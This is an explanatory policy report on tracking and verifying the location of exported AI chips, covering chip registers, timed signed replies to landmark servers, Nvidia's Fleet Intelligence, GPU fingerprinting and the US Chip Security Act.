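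Baker's estimates suggest that the costs of a full treaty would be manageable. He assumes a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist today, and a serious violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would need to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting such a violation. He estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, in addition to its seals. He puts the cost of interruptions to data centres at about 0.006% of world economic output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections, but warns that these calculations are very rough.

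Return requests would mostly involve shipping chips rather than sending out inspectors, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They also argue that the requests would add little to the work data centres already do. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The argument holds for a site with 100,000 chips, which would already replace about 450 a year, so 30 return requests would add about 7%. A site with 1,000 chips would replace only four or five, so 30 requests would increase the work more than sixfold. BIS could lend replacements while it checked the originals, or send fewer requests to small sites and accept a lower chance of detecting violations there.

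### Commercial secrets, resale and repair

A complete register would show how much computing power each company has and where. Competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would value that information. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information and threats to personal privacy among the main risks of governing computing power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any such system and investing in technologies that protect privacy.

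Baker replies that states have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all have told international inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Chip owners may worry more about inspectors getting close to valuable software and data. Baker thinks engineers could largely solve this by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them, but they still have to do that work.

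An inspector can check whether a chip is present without seeing the data on it, and BIS already receives confidential information about exports. A register for export controls would therefore expose much less than an inspection of how companies use their chips, though foreign customers might still object to giving the American government an up-to-date inventory of their chips.

Resale makes the register harder to maintain. Only a few large distributors handle Nvidia's chips, but they supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anybody could follow every chip through all these resellers, especially when the records belong to foreign companies. The liability rule would help deter established businesses, which have money and a reputation to lose, but would do little to deter a shell company that registers as the last owner and then disappears.

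Ordinary repairs would also cause errors. If a technician replaced a faulty chip and nobody updated the register, an inspector would find one chip missing and another that shouldn't be there. Owners would need a quick way to report replacements, and inspectors would have to treat a single mismatch as a reason to ask questions. A register could at least reveal suspicious patterns. At the failure rate in that study, about 45 of an owner's 10,000 chips should fail each year, so an owner who reported 500 broken chips would need to explain why.

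### Chips already sold

A register started today would miss every chip already in use, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers are thought to have taken to China. Governments could require owners to declare their existing chips, but anyone holding smuggled ones would have a strong reason not to.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious search. Its draft treaty would halt development of AI far more capable than humans, and the United States and China would lead enforcement. Member states would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. That is about two ordinary AI servers, which cost roughly $500,000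 in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

Even without a treaty, chips sold before the register began would matter less as companies bought new ones. If the computing power of chips sold kept doubling every nine months, as it has recently, then after three years these older chips would provide only about a sixteenth of all the computing power ever sold. They could still run AI models for many users and train smaller ones, so a register would limit growth in the number of unrecorded chips long before it accounted for the existing ones.

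## Checking a chip's location once it is switched on

A register records where an owner says a chip is, and an inspector can confirm that location only for the day of a visit. Once the chip is running and connected to the internet, a computer elsewhere can check far more often by timing how long the chip takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby.

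*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the idea in detail. Brass and Aarne concluded that manufacturers could probably add location verification through software, using security hardware that AI chips already contain. Owners would be able to prove roughly where their chips are, and regulators could question those who didn't. Nobody could use the method to follow a chip without the owner's cooperation.

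### Timing a signed reply

The check relies on a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. It adds a clock to the signed replies that chips use for attestation:

1. The landmark generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the private key in its hardware. Most AI chips can't manage an internet connection themselves, so the main processor of the AI server passes the messages back and forth.
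3. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock.
4. The landmark checks the signature and discards the reply if it isn't the chip's.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be unpredictable, or somebody could prepare the answer in advance and the timing couldn't be used to locate the chip. The landmark does all the timing, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock.

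Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space, but only about 200 km in the glass of an optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. If *t* is the round trip in milliseconds and *d* the distance in kilometres, then

*d* ≤ 100 × *t*.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply in less than about 19 milliseconds means the chip is not there either.

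The chip spends some of the 8 milliseconds signing the number. If signing took 3 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 5, and the chip must be within 500 km of the landmark. The landmark's operator can subtract the signing time only if the chip can't sign any faster. If the operator doesn't subtract it, the circle is larger than necessary but still contains the chip.

Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly the speed of light, so the strictest version of the rule allows 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. The 8-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,200 km of Singapore, which still excludes Hong Kong. But a larger circle makes it harder to clear lawful chips. After some experiments with real internet delays, IAPS thought this limit might fail to clear more than half of the chips that were where they should be.

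### A landmark in Osaka

IAPS illustrates the method with a landmark in Osaka and measured delays between data centres. Its report uses one-way times, which are half the round-trip times.

| Chip's real location | Round trip to Osaka | Greatest possible distance | Could it be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | No |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | Yes |

The Tokyo result rules out China by only a narrow margin. The nearest point in China, beside the North Korean border, is about 960 km from Osaka, so a reply 0.3 milliseconds slower would not have ruled it out. Under the stricter rule of 150 km per millisecond, the circle would have a radius of 1,400 km and include Shanghai.

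Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so the calculated limit is more than twice the true distance. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, because a chip in the same city could reply in a millisecond or two. IAPS therefore suggests a landmark for each major city or small region in East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe, where chips may be close to a restricted country. Western Europe, Africa, Australia, and North and South America would need only a few each.

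IAPS expects the world to need several dozen landmarks at most. They could be ordinary servers, costing $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty landmarks would therefore cost at most $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a landmark network much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top of that range would be only $12.50 per chip a year if the network covered a million chips.

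### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply proves that a chip is close, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly, because internet traffic seldom takes a straight path and can wait in queues at busy points. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm and Munich, then back to Stockholm and on to Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. It travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

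These delays can be much longer than the signal's travel time. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. Any two places on Earth are within about 20,000 km of each other, so a reply that takes longer than 200 milliseconds could come from anywhere.

A regulator would therefore set a time limit for each landmark, based on the landmark's distance from the nearest restricted country. If a chip replies within the limit, it is not in a restricted country. A slower reply leaves the chip's location unknown, so someone has to try again or look for other evidence.

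Repeating the measurement often helps, because delay can only make the chip appear farther away than it is. If 19 replies take 30 milliseconds and one takes 8, the chip must be within 800 km of the landmark. Repetition won't help if every reply takes the same roundabout route. The landmark may then need a more direct connection to the chip's internet provider.

A change in a chip's usual delay can also be a sign that it has moved. For example, a chip that has replied in about 8 milliseconds for months might suddenly take 40. The same jump could happen because the data centre changed its internet provider, so IAPS treats it as a reason to investigate.

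### How several landmarks narrow the area

Each reply places the chip within a circle around the landmark that received it, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Bangkok each receive a reply from the same chip in 8 milliseconds. Each circle then has a radius of 800 km and covers about 2 million square kilometres. The cities are about 1,430 km apart, so the circles overlap only in a lens-shaped area about 170 km wide and 700 km long.

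The overlap between the two circles covers about 85,000 square kilometres, or 4% of either circle, and much of it is sea. A chip on land would have to be in southern Thailand or the northern tip of Malaysia. If its owner had registered it in Singapore, only the reply to the Bangkok landmark would prove the register wrong.

More landmarks can shrink the area further, especially if they surround the chip. If they are all on one side of it, their circles overlap heavily, so the extra replies barely narrow the area.

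An unsigned proposal that shares the IAPS report's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a way to get tighter location estimates than calculations based on the speed of light alone. It draws on interviews with seven academics. Landmarks first measure how long messages take to travel between them, since the distances between them are already known. The operator uses these results to work out how far a message typically travels in a given time in that region, then applies the same relationship to the chips. Each landmark would measure the delay about 20 times and use the shortest result.

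This calibration replaces a physical limit with a statistical one. The proposal would set the curve so that about 95% of the landmark measurements fall below it. In the other 5%, the true distance would be greater than the curve suggests, so this method, unlike the speed-of-light calculation, can place a chip too close to a landmark. An operator could use the tighter estimate to choose which chips to investigate and the physical limit to clear them.

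### Measured accuracy

The proposal cites two tests of methods like these. In 2022, Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz reported a median error of less than 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe. In 2024, Peiyao Sheng and colleagues reported similar accuracy using 450 landmarks in the United States. IAPS also cites a 2023 study that found a median error of less than 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed, but it gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods generally.

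With a median error of 100 km, half the estimates were off by more than that. This is usually accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but in some places it is not accurate enough to tell Taiwan from mainland China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a landmark in Taipei would need a reply in less than two milliseconds, including the time the chip spends signing, to rule out mainland China by the physical limit on signal speed.

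The European and American tests located ordinary computers on the internet. They don't show how long an AI chip takes to sign a number, or how well the method works in countries with fewer direct connections. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, but give no accuracy figure. They think governments could start using timed replies in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates the method as highly feasible, but calls it "relatively low precision" and estimates that building it would take two to four years.

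### Satellites, network addresses, declarations and visits

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timed replies. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites and can usually locate itself to within 3 to 100 metres. But the signals are weak, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that they often can't get through data centre walls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners would probably have to install antennas, and that whoever ran the checks would have to pay for access to suitable satellite services.

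The larger problem with GPS is whether its location reports can be trusted. Ordinary GPS signals aren't encrypted, so a receiver can't be sure they came from a satellite. The receiver also calculates and reports its own position, whereas a landmark measures the delay itself. The American military has encrypted signals, but chip owners can't use them. Europe's Galileo satellites offer civilians signals that a receiver can authenticate. The unsigned proposal suggests using these signals alongside timed replies at data centres near a restricted border, where an error of 100 km matters most.

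An internet address can also suggest a location, because databases link blocks of addresses to places. However, the address shows where a connection joins the public internet, which may not be where the computer is. Phone networks locate handsets by the masts within range, but locating a chip this way would require an antenna on or beside it. IAPS considers both approaches too insecure to rely on alone.

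| Method | Typical precision | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 metres | Weak indoors, and ordinary signals are hard to trust |
| Phone masts and wifi | 50 to 500 metres in cities | Needs an antenna and relies on insecure networks |
| Internet address | Often a city or country | May describe the connection rather than the computer |
| Timed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs landmarks near the chip |
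| Owner's declaration | A full address | Only as reliable as the owner |
| Site visit | A particular rack | Expensive, and true only on that day |

A declaration and a timed reply work well together because the owner supplies a precise address, which timing can't do, and the reply shows whether the chip could be there. Avellar and Grunewald rate timed replies as highly effective and, unlike site visits, not invasive. They would use timing as a continuous first check and send an inspector or ask for a video tour if something looked wrong. BIS has good reason to prefer that order because it has so few export control officers abroad.

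### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It described the service as optional and said its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. According to TechInformed, which summarised a Reuters report, the software would estimate which country a chip was in partly from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

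Most of the service monitors the condition of chips, which is unrelated to smuggling. A data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to a technical post by Nvidia, the agent takes measurements including power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, and errors in its memory or connections. The agent sends these readings to Nvidia, and the operator sees them on a dashboard, which can reveal a chip that is overheating or about to fail. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects.

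The chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. An Nvidia service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a single-use number among the results, like the random number from a landmark. A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running approved firmware, but does not by itself show where the chip is.

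According to the public manuals, the operator enters each machine's location. In NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators assign each machine by hand to a "compute zone", which can be a data centre, state or country. The agent's manual, NVIDIA's *Usage*, describes the zone as an optional label that the operator can later overwrite. Neither manual describes a timing measurement that could test the declared zone.

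Nvidia nevertheless says the tool verifies where chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Both accounts could be correct, because Nvidia could be timing the messages at its own servers without mentioning this in the manuals. But without a published method or error rate, outsiders can't judge how good the location check is.

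Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data-centre chip: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The signed integrity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, which appear in most of the known smuggling cases, are Hopper chips, so the service can monitor them but can't use a signature to confirm what they are. The agent's installation check also accepts two other generations, including the A100's, although Nvidia's post doesn't list them as supported.

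On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took about 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The covered chips are unlikely to be the ones at greatest risk, because customers chose to install the agent and can remove a machine from the service with a single command. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional service may do little to stop smugglers. Nvidia now plans to require the service for some foreign cloud companies.

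### Fingerprints as an alternative to keys

A signature shows which chip replied only if nobody else has that chip's private key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by somebody with physical access to the chip. The chip's owner has that access and can keep it for years.

They propose identifying a chip by how it behaves instead. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the parts succeed, so that order forms a fingerprint of the GPU. The landmark sends a number, called a seed, that changes how the race runs. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before selling it, and the landmark would later use each seed only once.

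Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times per GPU with each of two seeds. They stored eight fingerprints from each set of ten and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single fingerprint identified the GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of the two, they were right every time, though the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 98.5%.

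These are good results for telling 24 chips apart, but a register might contain millions, so two would be far more likely to look alike. Tee and Happel did not measure location, and they have yet to show that the fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves to another data centre.

Timing would be difficult with this version of the program. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark can measure only the total time for the run and the journey. A 10-millisecond variation in the run would change the possible distance by 1,000 km. To keep the error below that, run times would have to stay within about 0.3% of each other, and nobody could have a way to speed up the program. A key avoids most of this problem because signing a number takes much less time.

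### What a location check leaves out

Timed replies cannot locate chips at the port, because the chips are boxed and have no power. The method works only after someone has installed them and connected them to the internet. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that it would not detect diversion during shipping or storage. In the scheme that prosecutors attribute to Greg Lui, timed replies could have revealed that the servers never started running at their declared addresses, but by then the servers would already have arrived in China.

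Owners also have to cooperate by letting the landmarks' messages through, because data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside. The unsigned proposal would require owners to do this and to report when they sell a chip or take it out of service.

Owners may try to deceive a location check. IAPS expects the check to deter companies that fear being caught more reliably than it deters governments willing to spend heavily on defeating it.

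A location report doesn't stop a chip from working, either. If a reply showed that an H200 was in Shanghai, American officials could only pursue whoever had bought or exported it. IAPS discusses a separate feature called region locking, which would switch off a chip or slow it down if nobody could verify its location. Some printers already refuse ink cartridges from another region in a similar way. Region locking would make a false result much more harmful, since a broken cable or a faulty landmark could stop a lawful data centre.

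A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent an AI server in Malaysia over the internet, and every timed reply will correctly place the server in Malaysia. BIS's November 2026 rule covers some of these rentals, but enforcing it requires customer records.

### What silence from a chip means

Someone who has smuggled a chip into China has little reason to let it reply to a landmark server. If timed replies became common, a smuggled chip would therefore be more likely to send no reply than to send one showing it was in China. IAPS includes chips that have stopped reporting, or never started, among those regulators should look at.

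A chip may fail to respond for many innocent reasons. It may be broken, not yet installed or switched off to save power. A new security setting may be blocking the landmark's messages, or the landmark itself may have failed. Any of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong that were still in their boxes would also have failed to respond for lawful reasons.

How long a chip stays silent can help separate these cases. As an invented example, suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 200 and taken them offline for good. Of the rest, 3% are silent for at least a day, 0.3% for at least 30 days and 0.1% for at least 90 days.

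| Silent for at least | Lawful chips | Diverted chips | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,994 | 200 | 6% |
| 30 days | 299 | 200 | 40% |
| 90 days | 100 | 200 | 67% |

An officer who investigated every chip after one day of silence would waste most of the effort. After 90 days, two in three investigations would find a diverted chip, but its new owner would have had three months to use it. A regulator could shorten the wait by asking owners to report planned shutdowns in advance, which would immediately explain many of the lawful silences.

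Chips that don't reply are also more suspicious in groups. If one chip out of 1,000 stops replying, it has probably failed. If 600 from the same buyer stop on the same day, the cause may be a power cut, but they should reply again once the power returns. A new buyer whose chips have never replied in the weeks since delivery deserves a visit sooner than an established data centre with a few gaps in its record.

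Location checks work only with a register of chips, because a missing reply is informative only if one was expected. Chips smuggled before the register began aren't on it, so nobody will notice when they don't reply.

If a chip does not reply, it is reasonable to treat its location as unverified and ask the owner to account for it. The owner could often do this by switching the chip on and connecting it to the internet for a few minutes. If the chip is in storage, an inspector could check the seal on its crate. Some lawful data centres keep their computers off the internet for security, so a site visit or a return request would have to replace the timed reply there.

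## The dispute over compulsory location checks

Timed replies can locate a chip only if its owner takes part, and an owner who has diverted chips won't volunteer. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require some form of check on advanced AI chips that go abroad. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed that bill, so the Act was not yet law.

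### What the Act would require

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Act on 15 May 2025, and the Republican Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate. The original version would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to a chip before exporting it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The main House sponsor, the Republican Bill Huizenga, has since loosened several terms.

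His version of 28 June 2026, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers the chips and computers that American export rules list under 3A090 and 4A090, some related categories, and products that do much the same job. It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres, and it leaves out ordinary central processors, most network chips and anything inside the United States. Any covered product sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted it. The text accepts several kinds:

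- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another company the department trusts, confirming that it can account for all its chips and has kept control of their operation, repair and disposal;
- timed replies to a landmark server;
- any other method that the department thinks can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

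The department could set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a written statement from an American cloud company with a data centre in Ireland but demand timed replies from a new buyer in Malaysia. The choice matters because some methods are stronger than others. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly there to defeat the kind of visit that the Act would accept as an audit. The Act doesn't require auditors to check the key inside each chip, though the department could add that in its regulations.

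The original bill gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement. A House draft had extended this to a year by August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), and the June 2026 text keeps the longer deadline. The department would have to recommend methods to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the computing power of chips sold keeps doubling every nine months, the extra six months means that about 60% more computing power will have been sold before the rule takes effect. Some of those chips could be made to support location checks later, since timed replies need only new software.

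Huizenga also weakened the duty to report diversion. The 2025 bill would have made exporters tell BIS about diverted chips, but the 2026 text provides only that the department "may" include a reporting requirement. If it did, companies would have a reasonable time to repair the fault when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in lawful hands, and would then have to report the failure. They would therefore have to report a chip that had not responded for months, even if nobody had evidence that it had moved.

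The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. This would amount to a chip register, but the Act would not require anyone to create it.

The department would study possible stronger mechanisms within two years, and then annually for three years. It would examine their effect on a chip's performance and any new security weaknesses, and estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale, which nobody has yet measured. It could then make the mechanisms compulsory. The department could also waive the whole requirement if the checks were harming both American competitiveness and national security, and if its other powers could not deal with competition from unchecked foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and the figures behind the decision.

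### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Chip Security Act*. The Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the effort new urgency, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) noted.

Supporters then looked for a faster route than a separate vote in each chamber. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, every year for half a century, so members often attach other measures to it. In July the Senate's bill managers planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Jim Banks's office. The related bills were the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips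 to China, and the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. The technology industry opposed all three.

The November elections and the scrutiny of Nvidia's customer Megaspeed helped the sponsors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to succeed him in January, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had, however, called for the government to explore location verification.

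On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the three bills had changed little and that leaders might release the final text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it.

### Whether the technology is ready

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" is the fairest of these criticisms. Developers have demonstrated timed replies on H100s, but nobody has shown that the method works on hundreds of thousands of AI chips in countries with poor connections.

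The claim that the checks are infeasible is harder to defend. The June text accepts a stock count or a signed statement, which companies already know how to produce, and it limits the department to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. The objection would have been stronger against the 2025 bill, which centered on location technology.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately took a different view from its trade association. According to Infobae, he told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, Nvidia has not confirmed the account, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself.

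People who know the hardware offer better evidence. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Nvidia itself now describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that verifies where chips are, so it would struggle to argue that nobody can build one. Its trade association could still argue, with some justification, that a tool that works for willing customers may fail against smugglers.

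*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the 2025 draft did not explain how anyone would verify a chip's location after an attacker had broken into its secure hardware, or what would happen to users who faked their signals. Under the 2026 text, companies might have to report evidence of faked signals, and breaking the rules would count as an export violation, but the text leaves the technical problem to the later studies.

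Nvidia also disputes the scale of the smuggling. In October it told *MIT Technology Review* that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's figures suggest otherwise. If all the alleged diversions it listed for 2024 and 2025 took place, and if its estimate of China's total is right, those chips alone would provide about a seventh of the country's AI computing power. However, no court has yet ruled on the two largest allegations, which concern Super Micro and Megaspeed.

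### Larger exports to countries with a risk of diversion

Supporters argue that checks would help honest buyers as well as catch dishonest ones. A BIS official who receives an application for 10,000 chips for Malaysia may be unable to tell a real data centre from a front for a Chinese buyer. Refusing the application costs an American company a sale, but approving it may put the chips in China. Approval would be less risky if the official could confirm every week that the chips were still in Malaysia. The August 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives predicted that more partner countries would receive "streamlined and larger shipments".

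This has become more relevant since BIS's November 2026 rule extended licensing to Malaysia and several other countries. But the Act only calls for the department to recommend ways to make export controls more flexible for chips with security mechanisms. The department could recommend none, and the Act doesn't guarantee anyone an easier licence.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Act to lead BIS to refuse more licences. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) does not consider whether BIS might relax its controls later, so both predictions could come true. Buyers would face the new conditions first, and any larger shipments would depend on a later decision.

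### Backdoors and kill switches

In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors that would allow remote access or control. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security. Nvidia strongly denied that its chips had backdoors, Reuters reported. Chinese officials had also criticised the American proposals for location tracking.

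A timed reply isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because the owner knows about it and can block it, and the chip returns only a signed number. But a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that the chip's software does nothing else, so even unfounded suspicion could reduce Nvidia's sales. CSIS likewise warned that badly designed rules could erode the trust that American dominance of the chip market depends on. This argument applies more to buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia than to those in China, because few advanced American chips can lawfully reach China.

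Outside attackers are a separate worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that compulsory location checks could make American chips, and the systems that use them, less secure. To answer a landmark, a data centre has to let outside messages reach a program that can use the chip's key, and a flaw in that program might let an intruder in. An operator could reduce the risk by accepting messages only from known landmarks. A site that keeps its computers off the internet could use audits instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, presents this option as a protection for such sites.

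Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds in *The Chip Security Act* by claiming that the Act forbids all three, relying on a clause about mechanisms that would hinder a chip's operation. But the June 2026 wording is weaker than a ban. Nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or a change to the hardware. The Secretary would therefore have no duty to impose one, but the clause doesn't forbid the Secretary from doing so, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers.

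Foster wants to go further. According to Infobae, he plans a bill for 2027 that would require operators to have a licence to run advanced processors, and each processor to verify its licence before it could connect. The Chip Security Act would only let officials locate a diverted chip, while Foster's proposal could make the chip useless to whoever had it. His proposal would also give foreign buyers a much stronger reason to worry about American control over their computers.

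### The cost of each kind of check

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that signals from the chip would be the cheapest of the Act's main options. Infobae, which cites *MIT Technology Review* for this, does not give CSET's method or figures. Other cost estimates for signals are also low. IAPS expected a system of timed replies to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's higher estimate for the landmark network was $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

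For comparison, suppose inspectors had to visit 1,000 foreign data centres once a year, and each visit took two people four days, including travel. The visits would take 8,000 working days a year, about three times the combined working days of BIS's dozen or so officers abroad. CBO puts the average pay and benefits of the BIS staff who would administer the Act at $240,000 a year. At that rate, and with each inspector working 220 days a year, the visits would cost nearly $9 million a year, plus travel costs.

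The cost of annual visits is within the range for the landmark network, so signals aren't necessarily much cheaper. But a landmark can check a chip every day for little extra money, while monthly visits to the same sites would cost more than $100 million a year. Inspectors would still have to visit data centres that stay offline.

The government's own costs would be small. CBO expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more employees to write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. This would cost a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, which Congress would have to provide.

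CBO also found that the Act's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which a bill counts as a major burden. This estimate covers companies that need no licence but would have to give the department information. It leaves out whatever licensed exporters would spend on the checks, because federal law does not treat the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

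### Nvidia's requirement for AI clouds abroad

On 30 November 2026, when the Act was close to being included in the defence bill, Nvidia announced its own requirement. AI cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence so that export officials can audit the chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*. CBS News says the rule applies to "some" of these companies. Nvidia did not name any, but Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests the rule could affect Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

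Cloud companies are a sensible place to start because they hold large numbers of chips, and Megaspeed, the customer at the centre of the November scrutiny, runs data centres. A monitoring program on every machine might have revealed sooner the gap between the GPUs Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia counted at its sites. Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation in the United States, says it complies with export law. On 23 November the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

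However, the requirement covers much less than the Act would. A foreign company that buys AI chips for its own research doesn't rent them out, so it wouldn't have to install the software. Customers of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, wouldn't have to install it either. The software's weaknesses would also remain, including the lack of a signed check for H100s and H200s.

Nvidia can also change its requirement or make exceptions for good customers. Under the Act, the department would set the rules for every chip designer and could penalise a company that ignored them.

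The requirement would have done little about the scheme that prosecutors attribute to Greg Lui. The scheme did not need a cloud company to switch the servers on in Malaysia, so Nvidia would have had no customer there to ask for a report. The Act could cover such a sale only if the department required proof that the servers had arrived and started running where the buyer said they would.
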